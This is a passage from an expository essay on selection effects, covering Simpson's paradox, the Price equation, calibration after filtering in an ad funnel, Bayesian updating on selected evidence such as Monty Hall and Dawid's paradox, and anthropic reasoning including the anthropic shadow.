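When the cases belong to groups, the selection gap has two parts. One arises because some groups lose more of their members than others, and the other because some members of a group are more likely to be lost than the rest. Write X̄ for a group's average value of X, and S̄ for the fraction of the group that gets into the data. Then

Cov(X, S) = Cov(X̄, S̄) + average of Cov(X, S) within each group,

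where larger groups count for more. Dividing everything by P(S = 1) splits the selection gap into a between-group part and a within-group part. As Pan and Pan note, this requires no assumptions about how the variables are distributed.

The two parts can have opposite signs. Suppose a filter acts on two groups of 100 people, some of whom have a certain trait.

| Group | Holders before | Others before | Holders kept | Others kept | Share of holders before | Share after |
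|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 20 | 40 | 15 | 80% | 73% |
| Second | 20 | 80 | 2 | 12 | 20% | 14% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 42 | 27 | 50% | 61% |

The filter lowers the share of holders in each group but raises it in the two groups combined. In the first group, it keeps 50% of holders and 75% of the others, and in the second it keeps 10% and 15%. But most holders are in the first group, where the filter keeps 55 members, compared with only 14 in the second, so overall it keeps 42% of holders and 27% of the others. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined.

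The covariance between the groups is (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.14) / 2 − 0.5 × 0.345 = 0.0615. Within the groups it is −0.04 and −0.008, an average of −0.024. Dividing the between-group covariance and the within-group average by 0.345, the fraction kept, gives a rise of 18 points between groups and a fall of seven points within them, for the observed net rise of 11.

The parts can also cancel out. If the second group had kept 27 of the others instead of 12, the pooled share would be exactly 50%, as it was before the filter. Someone who checked only the total would find no selection gap, although the holders' share had fallen in both groups.

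If the filter runs repeatedly at the same rates, the reversal does not last. The share of holders is still 61% after the second round, but it falls to 54% after the third and 44% after the fourth. By then almost everyone left comes from the first group, so filtering between groups has little further effect, while the share of holders within the first group keeps falling.

*Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes a model in which groups of microbes mix and form again. One strain loses ground to another in every group, but groups that start with more of the losing strain grow larger, so its overall share can rise when the groups are pooled.

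### George Price's equation

Biologists know the covariance identity as part of a more general result, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970. Let w be the number of offspring an organism has, and d the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. From one generation to the next,

change in average trait = Cov(w, X) / E[w] + E[w × d] / E[w].

If w can only be 0 or 1 and nothing changes along the way, this is the covariance identity with w in place of S. The second term covers changes in whatever gets through. (An organism with no offspring has no d, which is another undefined outcome, but the equation multiplies it by zero.)

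George Price thought the idea applied well beyond biology. *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) repeats his example of a shopper who picks the best apples from a grocer's stock. The first term of the Price equation is the improvement from choosing well. If handling bruises the apples, the second term is the average loss of quality among those in the basket.

The antidepressant trials contain both terms. The share of positive trials rose by 30 percentage points between the FDA's files and the published articles. Leaving out trials accounted for 17 of these points, and the other 13 came from ten negative trials that were published as positive. In each of those ten, the authors had selected among outcomes, but in a count of trials this appears as a change in the trial itself.

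George Price also derived the split of selection into parts within and between groups, and he and the biologist W. D. Hamilton used it to study altruism. Altruists do worse than their selfish neighbours, but groups with many altruists may do better than groups with few. If the holders in the two groups of 100 are altruists, their share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole.

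### Does the split identify causes?

Many biologists have treated the two parts of the Price equation as the effects of two separate processes, selection between groups and selection within them. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the equation cannot justify this, because it is true whatever caused the organisms to survive. They use the biologist George Williams's example of deer. If fast deer are more likely to survive, a herd of fast deer will do better than a herd of slow ones, even if belonging to a fast herd doesn't help any of its members.

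The same thing happens in the two groups of 100 if the filter ignores groups and keeps half of all holders and a quarter of everyone else. The first group keeps 40 holders and 5 others, the second keeps 10 holders and 20 others, and the pooled share of holders rises from 50% to 67%. In the split, six of those 17 points are assigned to the difference between groups, but only because the first group started with more holders.

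*Independence and the Levels of Selection* (Bourrat, 2024) discusses a more extreme case from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Everyone in a group has the same height, and each individual's success depends only on their own height. Because height doesn't vary within groups, the split attributes all selection to groups, even though groups have no effect on anyone.

A rival method, contextual analysis, uses a regression to predict each individual's success from their own trait and their group's average. If the group average adds nothing to the prediction, the method finds no group-level selection, which is correct for the filter that ignores groups. Bourrat thinks the method also handles Sober's case, but this seems to require some variation in height within groups. Without it, an individual's height and the group's average are always equal, so a regression cannot separate their effects.

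The methods also give different results for the reversal. Both account for the full rise of 11 points, but the split divides it into a gain of 18 between groups and a loss of seven within them, while contextual analysis divides it into a gain of 22 from the group's average and a loss of 11 from the individual's own trait. The data cannot settle which is right, because the two methods use different definitions of a group effect.

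Bourrat rejects both because, under either, changing the strength of selection at one level also changes it at the other. In his simplest example, with two groups of two members each, lowering one member's trait value halves the strength of selection within that group but doubles it between groups, because the group's average has changed too. He prefers to measure each member's trait in isolation and attribute to the group only the difference that being in it makes, such as the extra resistance to drying out that woodlice gain by clustering.

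Okasha and Otsuka propose stating the causal assumptions first and then asking what would have happened without one of the processes. Glymour (2026) argues in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation* that this counterfactual reasoning is also poorly justified, so the dispute remains unresolved.

The split is a sound way to describe how a dataset came to differ from its target population, but it is less reliable for predicting what would happen if someone removed a filter. If journals began to accept every study, for example, authors would have less reason to search for a significant result, so the selection of results within studies would probably change too.

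### An advertising funnel

Search engines also filter advertisements in several stages. At Microsoft, a model scores each advertisement by how likely it is to be relevant to a user's search. Other software then discards many of the advertisements, and an auction uses the scores to choose among the rest. The scores need to be calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the advertisements with a score of 0.6 should be relevant.

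Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, measured calibration at several points in this process. They could do this because they judged relevance against a written standard instead of counting clicks, which gave them labels even for advertisements that no user saw. They sorted the scores into 50 bands and averaged the size of the error across the bands. In the two regions they studied, the average error was 1.56 and 1.85 percentage points at the model's output. After filtering, it was 7.84 and 8.09 percentage points, although the model had not changed.

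To find the cause, they split the average error among the surviving advertisements into three parts. Error here is the share of these advertisements that are relevant minus their average score, so a negative error means the scores are too high.

- **Inherited error** is the average error before the filter acts.
- **Composition shift** arises when the filter changes how many advertisements are in each band. If a model overrates only its high-scoring advertisements, a filter that keeps mostly those will increase the average error, even though the error within each band is the same as before.
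- **Residual shift** arises within bands. Among advertisements with similar scores, the filter keeps those that are more relevant than their scores suggest, or less.

If error is the trait and bands of scores are the groups, composition shift is the between-group part of the covariance and residual shift is the within-group part.

| Part of the average error after filtering | Region 1 | Region 2 |
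|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | +0.1 points | −0.8 points |
| Composition shift | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |
| Residual shift | −7.5 points | −7.0 points |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | −7.3 points | −7.8 points |

Nearly all of the error came from residual shift. Among advertisements with similar scores, the filter had kept the less relevant ones. Somani and colleagues do not say which of the filter's criteria caused this. A preference for high bids could explain it, if high bidders' advertisements tend to be less relevant than others with the same score.

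A perfectly calibrated score can become inaccurate for the candidates that survive a filter. In one example, 1,000 candidates have a score of about 0.10, and 100 of them are relevant, as the score predicts. A filter that uses additional information keeps 200 candidates, including 40 of the relevant ones. The covariance between error and survival is 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and dividing by the fraction kept, 0.2, gives an average error of 0.10 among the survivors. They are relevant 20% of the time, twice as often as their scores predict.

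A calibrated score remains calibrated after a filter if and only if survival and error have zero covariance among cases with the same score. This is true if the filter uses only the score, as when it keeps everything above a threshold, or only the score and random chance. The reason is the same as in the exam example, where selecting pupils by hours of revision left the regression slope unchanged. It is also true if the filter uses only information that the model had and the score is the exact probability given that information. More generally, the score remains calibrated if survival is independent of the outcome among cases with the same score.

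Somani and colleagues tested these conditions by simulating filters on public data. In data about advertisements from the company Criteo, filtering changed the average error by less than one percentage point when the filter and the model had the same information, and by about seven points when the filter had information that the model lacked.

Somani and colleagues adjusted the scores from Microsoft's model after the filter, using a sample of about 500,000 advertisements that had survived it. Better calibration at the model's output could not have fixed Microsoft's problem, because the scores there were already close to correct. In a live test, the adjustment reduced the calibration error before the auction from 784 to 314 basis points in one region and from 809 to 234 in the other. Users saw fewer advertisements and clicked on a slightly larger share of them, and revenue did not change significantly.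 The adjustment fits only the survivors of one filter, so Microsoft would have to repeat it whenever the filter or the mix of advertisements changes.

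## How should one update on evidence that was selected?

In general, one should condition on both the evidence and the fact that the protocol delivered it, where the protocol is the rule that decided which evidence people would collect and show. For example, when a filter keeps relevant candidates more often than irrelevant ones with the same score, passing the filter is evidence that a candidate is relevant.

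Write H for a hypothesis, E for the evidence, and S = 1 for the event that the protocol delivers it. Bayes' rule then gives

P(H | E, S = 1) = P(H) × P(E, S = 1 | H) / P(E, S = 1).

The important term is P(E, S = 1 | H), the chance that this evidence would arise and reach the observer if H were true. There are two ways to split it:

P(E, S = 1 | H) = P(E | H) × P(S = 1 | E, H) = P(S = 1 | H) × P(E | S = 1, H).

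The first split shows when it is safe to ignore the protocol. If the chance of delivery depends only on the evidence, P(S = 1 | E, H) is the same for every hypothesis and cancels out. The second split separates the chance that anything gets through from the chance that it looks like E. If the observer was bound to receive something, P(S = 1 | H) is 1 for every hypothesis, and only the chance that it looks like E matters.

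### Eddington's net

*A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* credits the best-known example to the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who published it in 1939. Suppose someone catches n fish from a large pond, all longer than 10 cm, and wants to know whether all the fish in the pond are that long or only half. If the net takes fish at random, the chance of such a catch is 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/2^n under the second. The catch therefore favours "all" over "half" by 2^n to 1, or 1,024 to 1 for ten fish.

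But if the net cannot hold fish under 10 cm, every fish in it will be long under either hypothesis. P(E | S = 1, H) is 1 for both, so the lengths don't support one over the other, even in a catch of 10,000 fish.

The size of the catch can still be evidence if the fishing effort is known. Suppose a sonar shows that 20 fish swam into the net. If all the fish in the pond are long, the net will hold all 20, while if half are long it will hold about ten. A catch of 20 favours "all" by 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one, and a catch of 19 rules it out. The sonar has turned truncated data into censored data. Without it, a catch of ten might mean that ten long fish met the net, or that 20 fish did and half were short. (The choice of net can be evidence too, as Kotzen points out in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (2012), if whoever chose it knew what was in the pond.)

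### Monty Hall

A game show contestant picks door 1 of three. One door hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, Monty Hall, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers a switch to door 2. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant advised switching and received thousands of letters, as Rosenthal recalls in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (2008). Many professional mathematicians insisted that she was wrong.

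She was right about the usual version of the puzzle, in which the host knows where the car is and always reveals a goat behind a door the contestant did not pick. But several other protocols could produce the same scene.

| Host's protocol | Chance of this scene if the car is behind door 1 | Chance if it is behind door 2 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat, choosing at random if both other doors hide one | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
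| Opens door 2 or 3 at random, and might have revealed the car | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, using door 3 if possible | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Always reveals a goat, using door 2 if possible | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reveals a goat and offers a switch only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

People who think switching makes no difference usually condition on the car not being behind door 3, but they learned that the host opened door 3. Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities* that the simpler calculation is correct only if the host was equally likely to open door 3 whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2. The usual host is not, because he must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 but can open either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1.

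*Josh Miller's alternative, more intuitive, formulation of Monty Hall problem* (2019) gives a version with tennis players that may be easier to accept. One of three players is a professional who always beats the other two, evenly matched amateurs. You guess that the professional is A. Then B plays C and wins. B was certain to win if B was the professional, but had only an even chance if A was, so B is now twice as likely as A to be the professional.

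Small differences in wording can change the protocol. In Rosenthal's "Monty Fall" variant, the host opens a door by accident, which is meant to make switching pointless, as in the second row. Pynes argues in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* that the puzzle as Rosenthal states it is logically equivalent to the original.

### What if the protocol is unknown?

Sometimes the best decision is the same under every plausible protocol. Suppose the contestant knows that the host always reveals a goat, but not how he chooses between two goats. If he opens door 3 in that situation with probability q, switching wins with probability 1 / (1 + q). This is at least 1/2 whatever q is, so the contestant can safely switch. But if the host might offer a switch only to people who have picked the car, the probability that switching wins could be anything from 0 to 1.

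One answer is to treat the protocol as another unknown and average over the possibilities. For a contestant who is 80% sure of the usual host, and otherwise suspects the host in the last row, the chance of the scene is 0.5 if the car is behind door 1 and 0.8 if it is behind door 2. Switching then wins 0.8 / 1.3, or 62%, of the time. Switching would be a mistake if the contestant thought the host in the last row more likely than the usual one.

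Another answer is to plan for the worst case. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Probability Updating*, imagine that someone rolls a fair die and can say only "it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}" or "it is in {3, 4, 5, 6}". A roll of 3 or 4 allows either message, and the listener doesn't know how the speaker chooses between them. On hearing the first message, most people would give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4, but the true probability of a 3 could be anything from 0 to 1/3, depending on how the speaker chooses.

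van Ommen and colleagues treat the choice of message as a game against an opponent who wants the listener to predict badly. Under a standard way of scoring predictions, the safest answer is 1/3 each for 1 and 2, and 1/6 each for 3 and 4. It is also the correct answer if the speaker tosses a coin whenever both messages are true. They acknowledge that real senders rarely try to be as uninformative as possible. A company wants to look good, for example, and someone who knows that can usually do better than prepare for the worst.

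### The one-sided advocate

Suppose each piece of evidence about a claim has a 2/3 chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false. Three favourable pieces from someone who picked them at random would multiply the odds of the claim by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Now suppose they come from an advocate who would present three favourable pieces whenever their file of evidence contained that many. The right multiplier is then the chance that the file would contain at least three favourable pieces if the claim is true, divided by the chance that it would if the claim is false.

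| Pieces of evidence in the file | What three favourable pieces do to the odds |
|---|---|
| 3 | Multiply them by 8 |
| 5 | Multiply them by 3.8 |
| 10 | Multiply them by 1.4 |
| 20 | Multiply them by 1.02 |

An advocate who presents three favourable pieces of evidence from a file of three has left nothing out, so the case is as strong as it looks. If the file held 20 pieces, an advocate could nearly always find three favourable ones even for a false claim, so presenting them is almost no evidence that the claim is true. A listener should therefore ask how easily a skilled advocate could have made an equally good case if the claim were false.

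An advocate who presents every favourable piece of evidence also reveals how many pieces are unfavourable, if the listener knows the total. If the file contains ten pieces and the listener hears only four, the other six must be unfavourable. If each favourable piece doubles the odds and each unfavourable piece halves them, the listener should multiply the odds by 2^4 / 2^6, or 1/4. So four good arguments for a claim can be evidence against it, if there would probably be more were the claim true.

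The same reasoning applies when nothing is published. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, a trial succeeds 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% if it does not, and the manufacturer publishes only successes. If readers know that the manufacturer ran one trial and published nothing, they can infer that the trial failed, and the chance that the drug works falls to 20%. If there was only a 50% chance that the manufacturer ran a trial, the probability of seeing no publication is 60% if the drug works and 90% if it does not, so the chance that it works falls only to 40%. One benefit of registering trials in advance is that readers who know a trial took place can learn more from the lack of a published result.

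If the manufacturer publishes a success, and readers know that it ran at most one trial, they can take the result at face value. The chance that the drug works rises to 80%, even though the manufacturer would have hidden a failure. The decision to publish depended only on the result, so a success was equally likely to be published whether or not the drug works. Readers can't take the result at face value if the manufacturer might have run ten trials and published the best.

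A statement can be especially informative when the speaker was reluctant to make it. Grünwald and Halpern discuss a puzzle in which two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will be executed. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the others who will die. If a knows that the jailer avoids naming c whenever possible, then the answer "c" tells a that the jailer could not truthfully name b, so b will live and a will die.

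### Dawid's selection paradox

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid drew attention to a case in which a Bayesian estimate needs no correction for selection. Researchers test ten drugs and want to estimate the effect of the one with the highest score. That score is probably too high, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck (the winner's curse). Non-Bayesian methods therefore adjust for how the researchers chose the drug. A Bayesian estimate already takes all the data into account, including the fact that this drug scored highest, so it should be the same whether the researchers chose the drug in advance or because of its score.

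Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, works through the case with a normal prior. Assume that the drugs' true effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each score is the true effect plus random error with variance σ². The Bayesian estimate for a drug with score x is then

x / (1 + σ²).

If σ² is 4, the estimate is a fifth of the score. The best of ten scores averages about 3.4, and the true effect of the winning drug averages about 0.7, a fifth of that, so the estimate is right on average for winners. Senn checked this by simulating 1,000 sets of ten drugs, taking the winner from each of half the sets and a random drug from each of the others. In a regression of true effect on score, the slope was 0.20 for the winners and 0.19 for the random drugs.

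The reason is that whether a drug wins depends on its own score, which the Bayesian already knows, and the scores of the other nine. Under this prior the drugs' effects are independent, so the other nine scores carry no information about this drug. A drug that scores 3.4 therefore has the same chance of winning whether it is excellent or useless, and that chance cancels out of Bayes' rule.

The Bayesian still corrects the score by dividing it by five, but would do the same for a drug chosen by lottery. In a separate comment, Senn (2008) explains why even unbiased measurements need this correction. Even if scores are right on average for a given true effect, true effects may not match a given score on average, just as all Greeks are European but not all Europeans are Greek.

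### Senn's reply

Senn accepts the logic but objects that the result depends heavily on the prior. He argues in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013) that knowing that effects follow a particular bell curve is like having already seen the true effects of thousands of drugs. Few researchers know that much, but for one who did, nine more noisy scores would add nothing.

Suppose instead that the ten drugs are chemically similar, so they may all be good or all be bad. Senn adds a shared class average to the prior and writes γ² for the share of the variation in true effects that lies within a class. The drugs are independent, as before, if γ² is 1, and all have the same effect if it is 0. The table applies his formula to a winner that scores 3 when the other nine average 1, with σ² = 0.5.

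| γ² | Estimated effect of the winner |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 2.00 |

When the drugs are very similar, the other scores pull the winner's estimate down towards their own average. When the drugs are only slightly similar, the estimate rises above 2, because the others' good scores suggest that the whole class is better than the prior average of 0. One set of ten scores contains little information about γ², so the analyst has to supply most of it.

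Dawid's claim still holds in this model, provided that the analyst uses all ten scores, because they already show which one is highest. An analyst who knows only the winner's score needs a correction, and Lu and Deng (2016) derived an exact formula for it in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*. With ten drugs, σ² = 4 and γ² = 0.5, a winning score of 3.25 should give an estimate of 0.40, while dividing by five gives 0.65. If the scores share errors, as when one faulty instrument measures every drug, dividing by five can instead give an estimate that is too low.

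A flat prior, which treats effects of every size as equally plausible, causes more trouble because it does not shrink the scores at all. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) simulated 100,000 effects and selected the 932 with the most striking data. With the correct prior, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of those 932. Intervals based on a flat prior contained it for only 65.4% of them, compared with 95.1% of the full set. Dawid, in a later comment prompted by Senn's 2013 article, agreed that selection can make the choice of prior matter much more.

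Meta repeated 167 of its experiments on new samples, which made it possible to test such estimates on real data. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) used the first result of each experiment to predict the second. Shrinking every estimate with a normal prior reduced the average error by 12% compared with using the first result unadjusted. A method that shrinks very large effects less reduced it by 21%, which suggests that large effects were real more often than a normal prior implies.

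### Many candidates, or one candidate many times?

Senn adds that even a Bayesian with the right prior must sometimes correct for selection. Suppose researchers measure one drug 200 times, split the measurements randomly into ten groups of 20, and report only the group with the highest average. The reported average is again the highest of ten, but this time all ten are for the same drug, so the nine unreported averages do carry information about it.

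Yekutieli illustrates the difference with students. Their ability follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, their exam score is ability plus an error with variance 1, and a college admits everyone who scores above 0. A professor whose student scored 1 should estimate that student's ability as 0.5, with no correction for admission. Now suppose a schoolteacher is assessing one particular student and receives only a passing score, as if the student could resit the exam until they passed and nobody recorded the failures. If that score is also 1, the teacher should estimate the student's ability as only 0.10.

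Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, give the formulas. Write θ for the unknown quantity, such as ability, and y for the score. If every attempt involves a new θ, as with the college's applicants, then

P(θ | y, S = 1) ∝ P(θ) × P(y | θ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If θ stays the same until a score gets through, then

P(θ | y, S = 1) ∝ P(θ) × P(y | θ) / P(S = 1 | θ).

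In the first case, able students are more likely to be admitted, so admission is evidence of ability, which exactly offsets the inflation in admitted students' scores. In the second case, every student eventually passes, so passing is not evidence of ability and nothing offsets the inflation.

The same distinction applies to published research. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) shows that a Bayesian can ignore the journals' filter if each study concerns an unrelated effect drawn from a known distribution, but not if all the studies estimate the same effect. Mudd and colleagues likewise say that Meta needs no further correction when it tests many different product changes, but does need one when it tests a single change repeatedly and uses only the successful tests.

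Rasines and Young doubt that analysts can always tell which case they are in, and recommend correcting anyway to avoid bias. But that is not always the cautious choice. In Yekutieli's example, a professor who corrected unnecessarily would underestimate the student by as much as a teacher who left out a necessary correction would overestimate theirs.

### Selective reporting and optional stopping

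Optional stopping means watching the results come in and stopping when they look good. It resembles selective reporting, but Bayes' rule treats the two very differently.

Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 75% of the time. A researcher tosses it until she gets four heads, which takes five tosses, and reports all five. The data favour the biased coin by 0.75^4 × 0.25 / 0.5^5, or about 2.5 to 1. The ratio would be the same if she had planned to toss it five times, because her decision to stop depended only on tosses that the reader can see.

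A second researcher tosses the coin in batches of five and reports only the first batch with at least four heads, which has exactly four. Either coin would eventually have produced a reportable batch. Among such batches, 83% have exactly four heads if the coin is fair, compared with 63% if it is biased, because a biased coin more often lands heads all five times. The report therefore favours the fair coin by about 4 to 3, whereas the first researcher's report of the same result favoured the biased coin.

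If the coin is fair, a researcher who can stop whenever they like has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever getting evidence that favours the biased coin by 20 to 1, however long they keep tossing. But someone who repeats a conventional significance test at the 5% level after every new observation will eventually get a significant result even if there is no effect. A Bayesian with a flat prior has the same problem, because the resulting intervals often match the conventional ones.

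This defence of optional stopping depends on researchers reporting every experiment. A researcher who stops when the results look good, and never mentions the experiments where they did not, is also reporting selectively.

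## What if the observer must exist to collect the evidence?

A researcher who reports only successes has still seen the failures, but some filters leave nobody to see them. In 1974 the physicist Brandon Carter coined the term "anthropic principle" for the idea that the conditions people need to exist limit what they can expect to observe. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, calls the resulting distortions observation selection effects. They arise because every observation requires an observer in a suitable position to make it.

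Here, S = 1 in the updating rule means that somebody exists to receive the evidence. Most disputes about these effects concern whether to count P(S = 1 | H), the probability under each hypothesis that such an observer exists, or to treat their existence as given.

### Does life arise easily?

Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but that does not show how often it evolves on planets like Earth. Suppose the universe has a billion such planets, and intelligent life evolves on either one in ten of them or one in a million. There are then either 100 million inhabited planets or 1,000. In both cases, the inhabitants of every one find that intelligent life evolved on their own planet, so we would observe the same thing at either rate.

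Bostrom adds that a survey of aliens would not help, because they would all report that life had evolved on their planets too. The number of replies would be informative only to someone who knew how many planets there were. The existence of observers can still be strong evidence against life being extremely rare. If life evolved on one such planet in a trillion, a billion planets would have only a 0.1% chance of producing any observers.

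Life on Earth began early, probably within the planet's first billion years. Selection also weakens this evidence that life starts readily. Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and observers take four billion years to evolve from the first cells. All observers will then find that life on their planet began in its first 1.5 billion years, because on planets where life began later, observers did not have time to evolve.

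If life takes 100 million years to start on average, it has a 99% chance of starting within the first 500 million years, compared with 0.5% if the average is 100 billion years. A start that early therefore seems to favour the shorter average by 200 to 1. But among planets with observers, the chances are 99% and 34%, so it favours the shorter average by only about 3 to 1.

Some philosophers, including Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White, argue that the evidence to explain is that life evolved on this planet in particular. If so, life on Earth favours a one-in-ten chance of life evolving on a planet over a one-in-a-million chance by 100,000 to 1. Bostrom thinks this misdescribes the evidence, because observers would have found themselves on an inhabited planet whichever planets had life.

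### The firing squad

Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The philosopher John Leslie, who introduced the example in *Universes* (1989), thought the prisoner should look for an explanation, such as a plot to spare him. If each marksman misses one time in ten when trying to hit him, the chance of 50 accidental misses is 1 in 10^50. Even a prisoner who had put the chance of a plot at one in a million should now be almost certain of it.

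Sober originally argued that the prisoner cannot learn from his survival why the marksmen missed. The prisoner must allow for how the evidence reached him, just as someone using Eddington's net must allow for the size of its holes. Given that he is alive to observe the outcome, he was certain to find that the marksmen had missed, whether they meant to or not. His observation therefore has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses and favours neither. A bystander may still infer that the marksmen missed on purpose, because he could have watched the prisoner die.

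Leslie rejects the conclusion. He thinks it is plainly unreasonable for the prisoner to dismiss the misses because he would otherwise not be there to think about them. His objection doesn't identify the faulty step in the argument, and later critics of Sober disagree about which step it is.

Jonathan Weisberg accepts that the prisoner should take something for granted, but only that if he had died, he could not have observed it. This conditional is true whether he lives or dies, so taking it for granted does not make his survival certain, and survival is still far more probable if there was a plot.

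Kotzen objects to placing any facts about the observation in a protected background. If the background includes everything about how an observation came about, it includes the result, and then no evidence can support anything. Someone who caught a long fish in a fine net would have to take the long fish for granted. Kotzen therefore treats the prisoner's survival as evidence and asks how probable all the evidence is under each hypothesis. The two methods agree about Eddington's net because the size of the holes is unrelated to the fish in the pond. They disagree about the firing squad because the prisoner's survival depends on what the marksmen intended.

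| Philosopher | What the prisoner should take for granted | What survival shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | That he is alive to observe the outcome | Nothing about why they missed |
| Weisberg | That he could not have observed his own death | They probably missed on purpose |
| Kotzen | Nothing about his survival, which is itself evidence | They probably missed on purpose |

Kotzen concedes that once the prisoner has counted being alive as evidence, observing that he is alive adds nothing. But the prisoner wants to know whether to believe in a plot, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether the evidence is that he is alive or that he observes it.

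A betting argument supports Kotzen's side. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a game of Russian roulette with two identical-looking guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives, and must then play again with either gun. If survival were no evidence about which gun it was, the player would have no reason to keep it. Yet players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 0.1% chance, because they must survive the dangerous gun once.

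### Fine-tuning

If certain constants of physics had been slightly different, life as we know it could not have existed. Some philosophers take this as evidence that a designer chose the constants. *Anthropic Observation Selection Effects and the Design Argument* (Schnall, 2009) describes this as a relatively new version of the argument from design. The argument requires only that life is more probable with a designer than without one, even if it is improbable in both cases.

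Sober again objects that, under either hypothesis, observers were certain to find constants that allow life, because nobody could observe constants that ruled it out. Kotzen replies, as before, that observers are themselves more likely to exist if a designer wanted them.

One possible difference is that the prisoner existed before the shooting, whereas nobody existed before the constants took their values. Sober later accepted that if the constants could flip between right and wrong values from moment to moment, their staying right might favour design, but he maintained that this doesn't apply to constants that never change. Kotzen tries to show that earlier existence is irrelevant. Suppose doctors either stored a newly fertilised egg with care or threw it around the laboratory. The adult who grew from that egg seems to have good evidence that the doctors were careful, despite not having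 been born when the danger arose.

This answers only one objection to fine-tuning arguments. Weisberg later raised another, that once we know life exists, learning that it required fine-tuning adds nothing to the case for design. He argued that it could add something only if we assumed that a designer prefers a finely tuned universe to others that contain life. White replied in *What fine-tuning's got to do with it* (2011) that assumptions Weisberg had already granted were enough.

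A made-up example shows how fine-tuning could matter. Suppose the laws of physics are equally likely to be lenient or strict, with or without a designer. Suppose also that chance produces life in half of lenient universes and one in 1,000 strict ones, while a designer produces it in half of each kind. The existence of life then favours design by 2 to 1, and life under strict laws favours it by 500 to 1. However, the 500 to 1 figure assumes that a designer would be as likely as chance to end up with strict laws, and it is hard to see what could support any estimate of that likelihood.

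Bostrom discusses an explanation without a designer, in which the physical constants vary across a vast number of regions and observers find themselves only in regions that can support them. Crisford points out that if our existence were never surprising, fine-tuning would give us no reason to believe in those other regions either.

### The anthropic shadow

Scientists estimate how often asteroids strike or supervolcanoes erupt partly from traces on Earth. No one can find traces of a disaster that would have prevented them from existing. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses its title as the term for the possible histories that observers cannot see, and argues that their absence from the record makes such disasters seem less likely than they are.

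In their model, a catastrophe has probability P of occurring in some period, and observers survive it with probability Q. Take 1,000 planets with P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. The catastrophe strikes 500 of them, and observers survive on 50. The other 500 escape it. Of the 550 planets that still have observers, 50, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their past. In general, the share is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

By the covariance identity, the selection gap is −0.225 / 0.55, or −41 percentage points, which takes the share from 50% down to 9%.

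The true probability is therefore 5.5 times the frequency that survivors find. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in the historical record for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

The bias should affect hazards whose frequency we estimate mainly from evidence on Earth. Supervolcanoes are probably the best example. The eruption of Toba in Sumatra 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. The bias should be smaller for asteroids, because astronomers can count those that come near Earth and, in principle, check craters on the Moon. It should be negligible for a collision with a black hole, because estimates rely on what astronomers know about nearby stars.

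Ćirković and colleagues also criticise a well-known argument that particle accelerators are safe. In 1983, Piet Hut and Martin Rees reasoned that cosmic rays had struck the Earth and Moon at higher energies for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. But if such a collision had destroyed the Earth, no one would be left to record it.

Max Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid this problem in 2005 by using the ages of planets. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a disaster had time to strike. Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded with 95% confidence that such disasters are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average.

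### Survival is evidence too

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors tend to find too few catastrophes in their past but denies that they should correct for it. A long period of survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare, and this evidence exactly cancels the bias in the record.

Suppose people have survived 11 periods, with one eruption in that time, and know that each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone. They want to work out whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11.

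| What they observe | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if it is 1/11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| They survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 281 to 1 for 1/11 |
| There was one eruption, given that they survived | 39% | 9.9% | 3.9 to 1 for 1/2 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 72 to 1 for 1/11 |

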